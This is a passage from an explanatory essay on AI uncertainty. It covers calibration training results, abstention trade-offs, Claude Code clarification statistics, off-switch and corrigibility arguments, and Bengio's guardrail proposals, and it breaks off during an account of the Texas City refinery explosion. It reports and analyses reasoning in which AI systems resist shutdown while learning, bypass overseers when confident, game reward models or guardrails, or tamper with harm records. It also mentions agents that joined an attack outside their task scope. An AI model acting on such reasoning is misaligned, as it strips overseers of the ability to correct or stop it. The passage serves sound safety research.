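Kalai and colleagues also show why calibration without abstention does little for truthfulness. In the first stage of training, a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. Models tend to be well calibrated after this stage, because a model with systematically distorted probabilities could improve its training score by rescaling them. But these models still invent facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors.

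Later training often adds to the incentive to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which learns the same preference and scores the language model's answers. A plausible invented answer can then score higher than "I don't know."

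### Training for calibrated confidence

If rewards make models overconfident, different rewards might correct them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and changed the reward for each answer from the usual 1 or 0 to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 now earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01.

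A model cannot exploit this by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them, even though it would then be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues note that some other standard scoring rules lack this property and can reward wrong answers.

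They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares their method with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. The unfamiliar questions come from six other datasets.

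| | Ordinary training | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, familiar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, familiar questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar questions | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The improvement in AUROC matters as much as the fall in calibration error, because after ordinary training the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have been useful. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on the familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

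Even so, an average error of 0.03 would be too large for some decisions. In the example with a threshold of 0.95, a model that outputs a probability of 0.97 can overstate its success rate by only 0.02 before acting loses more than it gains on average.

### Whether models act on their confidence

An accurate confidence score prevents mistakes only if it affects the system's choices. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this by letting models answer or abstain, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. If a right answer is worth one point, a model should answer when it is more than about 9% confident under the lowest penalty, but only when it is more than 99% confident under the highest. The models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. As a result, they lost heavily when penalties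 were high.

The models would have lost much less if a simple program had read their stated confidence and applied the best threshold for them. The confidence scores therefore contained useful information that the models did not use when deciding whether to answer. This favours building the threshold into software around the model, where a developer can set L and check that the system applies it. It also weakens any claim that better calibration alone makes a model more cautious, because research that only improves the scores does not address whether the model uses them.

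### Agents that stop to ask

Some deployed agents stop to ask when a task is difficult. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

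The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Both reasons seem to concern what the user wants more than what is true. Doubt about facts more likely explains the 21% of stops in which the agent gathered diagnostic information or test results. Another 11% were to get approval before acting.

Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the numbers. The company also used Claude to classify the sessions. More importantly for risk, Anthropic counted how often the agent stopped but did not measure how many mistakes this prevented. An agent that asked at random, but more often on long tasks, could produce a similar pattern.

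As people check an agent's actions less, it matters more that the agent stops on its own. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which means many of them are still watching. But they have to notice a problem while the agent is working, which may be too late if the action is irreversible.

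Such actions seem to be rare. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). An agent that asked before each one would stop about 8 times in 1,000 actions. This rule needs no confidence score, but the agent has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Calibration becomes useful when 8 questions are too many, or when many reversible actions can add up to serious damage.

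### Confidence over many steps

Small doubts add up when an agent does a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 0.97 chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the result. Every step passes a threshold of 0.95, but the whole task has a 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, chance of success. To have a 95% chance of completing the task correctly, the agent would need a success rate of about 0.997 at each step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes a similar objection to the usual calibration measures, which can look good for individual steps even though a single failure often ruins the entire attempt.

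The steps also depend on one another. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) describe how an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can mislead an agent for the rest of a task and leave it highly confident in a completely wrong result. They found that agents' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.121 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.656 on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

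To correct this, they trained a small statistical model on records of agents' attempts. The model estimates the chance that an attempt succeeded from 48 features of the probabilities the agent assigned to its own text, including how those probabilities changed from one step to the next. It cut the calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* from 0.656 to 0.031. But AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from lowering the agents' confidence in general, and their successes remained hard to tell from their failures. On SimpleQA, AUROC improved more, from 0.655 to 0.752.

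The method of Zhang and colleagues mainly judges attempts after they have finished. This can stop a wrong answer from reaching a user, but it can't prevent a deletion made partway through an attempt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to estimate at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed, and rewarded them when their estimates matched the eventual outcome. The main experiment used a version of the same small Qwen2.5-7B model, which completed about 20% of its tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment.

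Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, again partly because the agent learned to be less confident overall. The first three steps of each attempt give better evidence that the agent's confidence distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

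These figures would justify acting only where mistakes do little harm. At a success rate of 66%, acting is worthwhile if the loss from a failure is less than about 1.9 times the gain from a success. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the agent should decline every task, even those it is most confident about. Hathidara also found that within the most confident 10%, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, and high-stakes decisions depend on this part of the scale.

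The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. When it tried the same task several times, its confidence became no better at predicting which attempts would succeed, except early in attempts in a second environment, TextWorld. Such an agent could hand a difficult task to a person before starting, but it would be less able to detect that a normally manageable task had begun to go wrong.

### The cost of abstaining

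A system that abstains can also withhold correct answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested models on the same questions with and without the option to abstain. Without it, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 64% of 2,000 SimpleQA questions correctly. With it, the model abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right.

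For every 1,000 questions, GPT-4o therefore avoided about 307 wrong answers and gave up about 415 right ones. The trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true for medical doses but is probably false for cooking suggestions. Some newer models have the opposite problem. Gemma 4 31B, released by Google in 2026, abstained on 17% of the questions it had got wrong and 14% of those it had got right, so it gave up few right answers but also avoided few wrong ones.

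The threshold rule assumes that doing nothing costs nothing, and in many situations this is false. A self-driving car that stops in a fast lane because it is unsure what lies ahead may cause a crash. If abstaining has a cost A, the system should act when

p > (L − A) / (B + L)

With B = 1, L = 19 and A = 5, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.70. A system that is 80% confident should then act, because acting has an expected loss of 3, while abstaining would lose 5.

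A low-confidence trigger is therefore only as useful as its fallback, meaning what the system does instead when it is unsure, so the fallback is worth designing well. A car that can pull over safely has a lower A than one that can only brake, so it can reasonably be more cautious. An agent unsure whether a database is a test copy could move it to an archive instead of deleting it.

Companies have commercial reasons to set thresholds too low. Customers notice every refusal and unnecessary question, while the harm from a rare mistake may fall on somebody else or appear months later. A company that considers only its own losses will choose a smaller L than the public would, and calibration will then help the system apply the wrong trade-off more accurately. Benchmark rankings give companies another reason to set low thresholds.

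Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and benefits from giving them more freedom, but the objection is reasonable, since users who face constant requests may start approving them without reading. Better discrimination would ease the conflict between safety and convenience, because an agent that asked mostly when it was about to be wrong could prevent as many mistakes with fewer questions.

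### Unfamiliar inputs

A threshold works worst where mistakes are most likely. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on data from San Francisco and then used in Boston in winter. Engineers can prepare the car for snow, but they cannot anticipate every situation, so they cannot confirm that the car will recognise every one it cannot handle.

A few unfamiliar cases can cancel the benefit of many good decisions. Suppose a correct act gains 1 and a wrong one loses 19, and a model acts in 1,000 cases with a stated confidence of 0.97 in each. In 950 familiar cases that confidence is accurate, and the model gains 380 overall. In the other 50 cases, which are unfamiliar, it is right only half the time and loses 450, which leaves a total of −70. The model overstates its average success rate by only about 0.02, and a test made up of familiar cases would show no error.

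Experiments by Damani and colleagues suggest that this problem is serious. Even with their calibration reward, the average error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21, and they describe such errors as often high in absolute terms. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers. If a stated confidence of 0.97 were too high by 0.21, the success rate would be 0.76, and 1,000 acts would lose 3,800.

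Part of the difficulty is how models produce their scores. Rudner and Toner describe a program that reads handwritten postcodes and divides its probability among the ten digits. If an insect is squashed on the page, the program still has to choose a digit. Adding a "none of the above" option does not solve the problem, because developers have no set of examples that covers everything else the program might see. They can train a model to be uncertain about a second set of data, but a medical system trained this way may still be confidently wrong about scans from a hospital with different equipment.

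A system can also respond to unfamiliarity directly. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that anomaly detectors could block unprecedented actions or switch a system to a conservative fallback. The detector would work regardless of the model's confidence, so it could stop an action that the model wrongly rated at 0.97. If it caught the 50 unfamiliar cases in the example and let the other 950 through, the total would rise from −70 to +380. But a detector can also miss unfamiliar cases, and Hendrycks and Woodside called detecting unusual images one of the hardest problems in image understanding.

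Rudner and Toner conclude that designers have to allow for a model that is highly confident and still wrong.

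## Uncertainty about goals: whether doubt makes a system defer

A confidence threshold restrains a system without changing its goal. But a system that tries to do what people want, and is unsure what that is, has its own reason to ask them and to let them stop it. Because this doubt is part of the system's goal, it could reduce an inherent hazard even under the narrow definition, which covers only models that pursue the wrong goals.

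### Moral uncertainty in a model of human values

Hendrycks and Woodside want a human value proxy, a model of what people value, to include moral uncertainty. A small calculation shows how that could change the behaviour of a system that optimises the proxy. Suppose the proxy gives one moral theory a probability p of being correct and a rival theory the rest. A drastic plan scores +100 under the first theory and −2,000 under the second. A modest plan scores +30 under both. On average, the drastic plan is worth

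100p − 2,000(1 − p)

The drastic plan is worth more than the modest plan's 30 only if p, the probability of the first theory, is above about 0.967. Under a proxy that sets p at 0.99, the drastic plan is worth 79, so the system chooses it. If the arguments for the theory justify only 0.95, the drastic plan is worth −5, and the system should choose the modest one. The system could make this mistake even if it knew every relevant fact.

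The calculation needs a common scale for the two theories, and it is unclear where one would come from. A theory that assigns enormous scores could also decide every case, even if it had only a tiny probability of being right. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest another method, an automated "moral parliament" that combines the ethical beliefs of several groups of people. A system would submit its decisions to the parliament, and a component that was unsure about a judgement could ask people for help. They think the parliament's redundancy would make it harder to game than a single theory, but they do not expect it to solve every problem.

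Hendrycks and Woodside list moral uncertainty in value proxies under interpretable uncertainty, but they list the moral parliament under alignment, the area they define as reducing inherent hazards. Their classification therefore already treats one kind of uncertainty research as reducing those hazards.

The reward models that developers use to train language models can also be gamed. A training process that searches through many possible answers tends to find the ones that the reward model overrates. A developer can train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as doubt. Suppose five reward models score one answer 9, 9, 8, 9 and −6, and all five give another answer a 5. The first answer has the higher average (5.8), but a system that goes by the lowest score would choose the second. This cautious rule fails if all five models overrate the same answer, which may well happen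 if they were trained on similar data.

Calibration is hard to measure for moral questions. A developer can check a model's 80% claims about birthdays against the actual dates, but nobody has a set of known correct answers for ethics. Researchers can test whether a model predicts how much people disagree about a case, and Hendrycks and Woodside mention work of this kind, but a model could pass that test and still be wrong about which side is right.

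### The off-switch game

A mathematical argument that doubt leads to deference comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action, and its aim is to do what is best for a particular person, but it does not know how good the action would be for that person. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch.
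- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting for the person's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best to wait, because the person knows whether the action is good.

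Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, because each mistake either blocks a good action or allows a bad one, and the robot loses 10 either way. Waiting is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot waits only if e is below 0.05. In this example, a robot that thinks the action is probably good will wait as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

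Sometimes a system should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's goal is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to let the toddler switch it off.

The severity of a mistake also matters. Suppose a bad action has a value of −190 instead of −10, and the robot is 95% confident that the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.5 − 9.5 = 0, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 19e, where e is the person's error rate, so the robot should wait even for a person who is wrong almost half the time. The incentive to defer is therefore strong when a mistake would be very serious, provided the robot knows how serious it would be.

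Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Incentive to wait = σ² × R − |μ| × P

R measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and P is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More doubt (a larger σ²) strengthens the incentive to defer, and a stronger opinion about the action (a larger |μ|) weakens it. If the person pressed the switch at random, R would be zero, and the robot would learn nothing about the action's value from being switched off.

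All of this depends on the robot aiming to benefit the person. For an agent with a different aim, a person's objection may be just an obstacle. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face knowing that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so more doubt about what OpenAI wanted would probably not have stopped them.

### How much doubt is right

Miscalibration can change the robot's choice. The table is based on the same action, worth either +10 or −10, and a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

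| Robot's confidence that the action is good | True probability | Robot's choice | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Wait | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Act | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Act | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | Wait | 8.5 |

The overconfident robot in the second row bypasses a person who would have prevented most of its mistakes. Correcting its confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 makes it wait for that person. This affects the robot more directly than adding a warning light would, because it changes the robot's incentive to keep its off switch.

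The robot in the third row is perfectly calibrated, but it still bypasses the person because it is right more often than they are. This is the best choice by the standards of the game, but the person has lost control of the robot and has only the robot's judgement as evidence that bypassing them was right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. They warn that an agent "overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct", and that an underconfident one will be ineffective. Adding extra doubt to make a robot safer therefore makes it less valuable to the person, and in their simulations this loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too certain has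 less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off, and one that is too uncertain defers too often to be of much use.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a later version of the game, in which a person signals their preferences to a robot and the robot uses the signals to estimate what the person values. If the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about those values, and uncertainty alone may not be enough.

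### When the system has learned enough

A system's doubt about what people want tends to shrink as it observes them, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that its deference would shrink too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the argument comes from MIRI, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. It is an objection to the approach of CHAI, a Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game.

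In Arbital's example, an AI system assigns a probability of one third to each of three accounts of what people value, U₁, U₂ and U₃. It believes that people know, at least in practice, which account is right. The system starts to act mainly on U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ must be wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each.

Suppose a compromise between U₂ and U₃ would be worth 40 by whichever account is right. If the system shuts down, people will pursue the right account themselves and achieve 60. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even if the system is much more capable than the people.

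However, the system can also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which account is right, and then use its superior abilities to pursue that account. If this is worth 95, the system will prefer it to shutting down. A system that expects to learn enough later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still in doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and only then decide whether to act.

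One attempted repair is to give the system a doubt that no evidence can resolve. But then the system can't learn anything from people's objections, so it has no reason to defer to them and will average over the possibilities instead. In an example from Arbital, a system is unsure whether the right goal is to make paperclips or staples. It might well fill half the universe with each, and would consider this better than anything people were likely to do.

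Defenders of the approach can reply that the system will end up with the right goal if it learns properly and the right account of human values is among those it considers. In that case, avoiding shutdown gives people 95 instead of 60, by their own standards. If the right account is missing, the system will become confident in a wrong goal, but defenders can attribute this to the list of accounts it started with rather than to the idea of deferring under doubt.

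This reply is right about where the fault lies, but a missing account is the sort of error people want an off switch for. According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, people would like a system to doubt its own method for working out what they value. That method might be wrong in a way the system cannot simply add to its list of possibilities. There is no generally accepted formula for this kind of doubt.

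Better calibration doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated system becomes more confident as evidence accumulates. A system that stayed doubtful just so people could keep correcting it would be underconfident.

### Errors the system does not suspect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the system's model of human values contains a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a system learns what a person wants while trying to help. The off-switch game is an instance of CIRL.

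In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. Unlike the system, the person knows which case applies. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system value the risky action at +54 in the cases where it is really worth −50.

A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person tells it to do, because it calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, so the person loses 2.5 on average from these cases. The person can gain at most 2 in each of the other cases, or 1.9 on average, so the system does more harm than good. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because a faulty system has no incentive to obey it.

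Carey's faulty system is perfectly calibrated on the question of which of the two cases holds, since it gives each a probability of 50%, but it assigns no probability to its own program being wrong.

In the example, the system would defer if it allowed for that specific error. Suppose it knew that one in ten such programs contains a sign error and that people give a random order 1% of the time. The probability that the program has a sign error and the person orders the safe action is about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that the program is right and the person orders the safe action at random is 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. Given that order, the system would calculate a probability of 0.05 / 0.0545, or about 92%, that its program was wrong, and would do as the person asked.

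But programmers would have to anticipate the error. Carey argues that a reliably correctable system would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

Another of Carey's examples shows how a system could pass a test of its own accuracy and still be wrong. The system follows a person's choices for a trial period and defers permanently if its model predicts them badly. The person always picks the better of two actions, but the model treats both as the same action, so its predictions appear perfect. When the trial ends, the system performs the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the system would never do it.

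Carey concludes that theorems about uncertain agents are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". A better design would have a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the program was faulty. In the first example, a system hard-coded to obey shutdown orders gives the person an average of 0.9 instead of a loss. But if the system can gain even slightly by avoiding situations where the button works, it will avoid them, and the loss returns.

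In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a goal in its own right. The system has five goals in a strict order of priority, with deference and preserving access to its off switch ranked above its task. Nayebi claims to prove that this works over many steps and with incomplete information. Such a system does not need to doubt its goals to defer, so calibration matters much less. The developer still has to give a trained model these goals, and a proof about an idealised agent does not show how to do that.

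### Repeated decisions, costly answers and private information

The original game has one round, and the system can ask the person without penalty. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) change these assumptions to see whether the system remains corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The system proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to ignore the order, do nothing that round, and propose the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave can restore obedience by letting the person also answer "wait", so that an order to shut down means no available action is worth taking.

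People find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so they will make more mistakes about long plans, and a system that accounts for this will sometimes disregard what they say. Breaking plans into small steps makes each step easier to judge, but the person then has to answer far more questions. In the example where the robot is 95% confident, waiting for a person who makes no mistakes is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 9, so the robot will go ahead without asking if the burden of answering is greater than 0.5.

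Freedman and Gleave find the way these systems fail somewhat reassuring, because the systems usually pause for more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. In a comment on the post, Gleave argues that an assistant that asks for approval only when it is uncertain is better than one that asks before every minor action, "so long as the robot has calibrated uncertainty". This gives calibration research a clear role, but only in a system that already has roughly the right aim.

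A system can also have reason to bypass a person who never makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values:

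| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. The person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy for the assistant is therefore sometimes to act without asking, even when the person is rational and shares its goals.

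Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. Between this case and the opposite one, the effect of information is hard to predict. The best assistant may defer less when the person has more information or when the two can exchange a limited number of messages. These changes never lower the value of the best joint policy, but they can reduce the person's control. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL system will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily and that the system knows what the person has observed. A powerful system and a busy human supervisor could easily fail to meet both.

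### Letting the probability of harm decide

Designers can also use uncertainty in a guardrail, a separate program that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. A guardrail does not require the system to doubt its own goals.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail should handle several plausible theories about the world. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates can hide the danger if the one who is right is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is safe but may rule out almost every action.

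Their solution is to look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the theory's probability given the evidence by the probability of harm according to that theory. It then finds the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's estimate of harm. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
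|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average estimate is the sum of the products, 0.127. Theory B has the highest product, so the guardrail uses its estimate, 0.30. If the blocking threshold is 0.20, the guardrail will block this action, while one that used the average would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations of the same process, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the guardrail's candidate theories, which is the same weakness as in the problem of fully updated deference. For situations that change over time, they use a stricter method, which takes the highest estimate from a set of credible theories. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and a setting, α, determines how unlikely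 a theory can be and still count as credible.

A simulated game tested these ideas in a setting meant to imitate conflicts between safety and profit. The agent has ten possible actions and explodes if its reward goes above a limit. When α was close to 0, the guardrail took many theories into account and blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent exploded often. At moderate settings, the stricter method performed much like using the average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

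An accurate probability doesn't protect against harm if the risk limit is too high. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

They also list unsolved problems. A guardrail has to translate "harm" from ordinary language into something it can compute, and its estimates will contain errors. A capable agent might learn to find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, just as an optimiser finds answers that a reward model overrates. An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data, so more data cannot show which of the two the guardrail should predict. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories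 and could treat tampering as harmful in itself.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

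Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want the predictor to be calibrated and to have no stake in the consequences of its predictions. Two features of its training are meant to achieve this. First, most of the text it learns from is labelled as a claim by a particular person or organisation, so that the predictor treats a stated goal as evidence about the speaker and does not adopt it. Second, the training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

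The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it abstains. If the probability of harm is 2% with the answer and 1% without it, answering roughly doubles the odds, and a strict guardrail would withhold the answer. If the probabilities are 51% and 50%, answering raises the odds by only about 4%, and the guardrail might release the answer. The rule therefore measures the danger that the answer adds, which matters when abstaining is dangerous too.

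Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training makes them more likely.

The proof does not cover ordinary miscalibration, because Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. They also measure safety against what the predictor could reasonably conclude from its data, which may differ from the truth, so a predictor can meet the standard and still miss a danger that its data give no evidence of. Nobody has yet fully specified the design that the argument concerns, since the method for labelling text exists only as a list of requirements.

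The proposal aims to reduce two hazards. The predictor is supposed to be safe mainly because its training gives it no goals, which would reduce an inherent hazard directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that the same training also makes the predictor accurate, so calibration and the absence of goals would both result from the training, rather than one causing the other. For an agent behind the guardrail, calibrated estimates only determine which actions go ahead. They don't change the agent's goals, and the guardrail is an active control, like a cut-off valve.

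*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises an objection to this second use. A guardrail has to be about as intelligent as the agent it checks, so it's unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. An agent can plan and carry out a long project, while a predictor only answers questions, which is one possible reason to use the agent. But designers can instead build the planning into ordinary code around the predictor, as Bengio and colleagues propose, so the objection has some force. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* also argues that such a guardrail cannot reliably block every harmful prompt.

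### Whether anyone has to read the doubt

In these designs, uncertainty affects what the system does without a person having to read it. The robot in the off-switch game waits because of what it believes, and a guardrail blocks an action because a number is too high. Much of this work therefore counts as interpretable uncertainty only in a broad sense, although Hendrycks and Woodside do ask for value proxies that represent moral uncertainty "accurately and interpretably".

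Most calibration research also deals with questions that have known answers. A model can be very well calibrated on such questions and still have no uncertainty about whether its goal is right, as Carey's faulty system shows.

Interpretability can still affect whether a system defers, because deference depends on how often people make mistakes. For the robot that is 95% confident in an action worth +10 or −10, acting is worth 9 on average. If its supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.5, so the robot bypasses the supervisor. If the robot can explain what it is unsure about, and the explanation reduces the supervisor's error rate to 3%, waiting is worth 9.2 and the robot waits. The benefit depends on the explanation improving the supervisor's decisions and on the robot knowing that it does.

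## Uncertainty shown to operators: whether it leads to better decisions

Hendrycks and Woodside compare a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. The comparison suggests how calibration could lower risk without changing the model. Operators who could rely on the confidence score would stop ignoring it and catch more of the model's mistakes.

Showing operators a confidence score can improve their decisions only if the score is accurate and they pay attention to it, understand what it means for the decision, and still have time to step in. Calibration research mainly makes the score more accurate. It can also help with attention, if operators learn from experience that the score is worth watching. Clearer displays can help operators understand the score, but neither calibration research nor clearer displays give them more time to act.

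### The explosion at Texas City

An explosion at a BP oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 is a good test of the analogy. It killed 15 people and injured 180. In its 2007 final report, the CSB, the US government board that investigates chemical accidents, found that a badly calibrated instrument was one of many causes.

Workers were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated a flammable liquid into a light part and a heavy part. The written procedure was to let the heavy part flow out to storage while new liquid came in. After a misunderstanding about where to send the liquid, the control board operator closed the outlet valve. The crew then pumped liquid into the tower for about three hours with little or none coming out.

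The operator judged the level from a transmitter that measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower. The table compares the transmitter's readings with the levels the CSB later calculated.

| Time | Transmitter reading (% of its range) | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
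| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At about 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down its side, and the pressure in the pipe forced open three relief valves. The liquid flowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, filled both, and shot out of the top. It formed a cloud of vapour, which most likely caught fire when a diesel truck backfired nearby.

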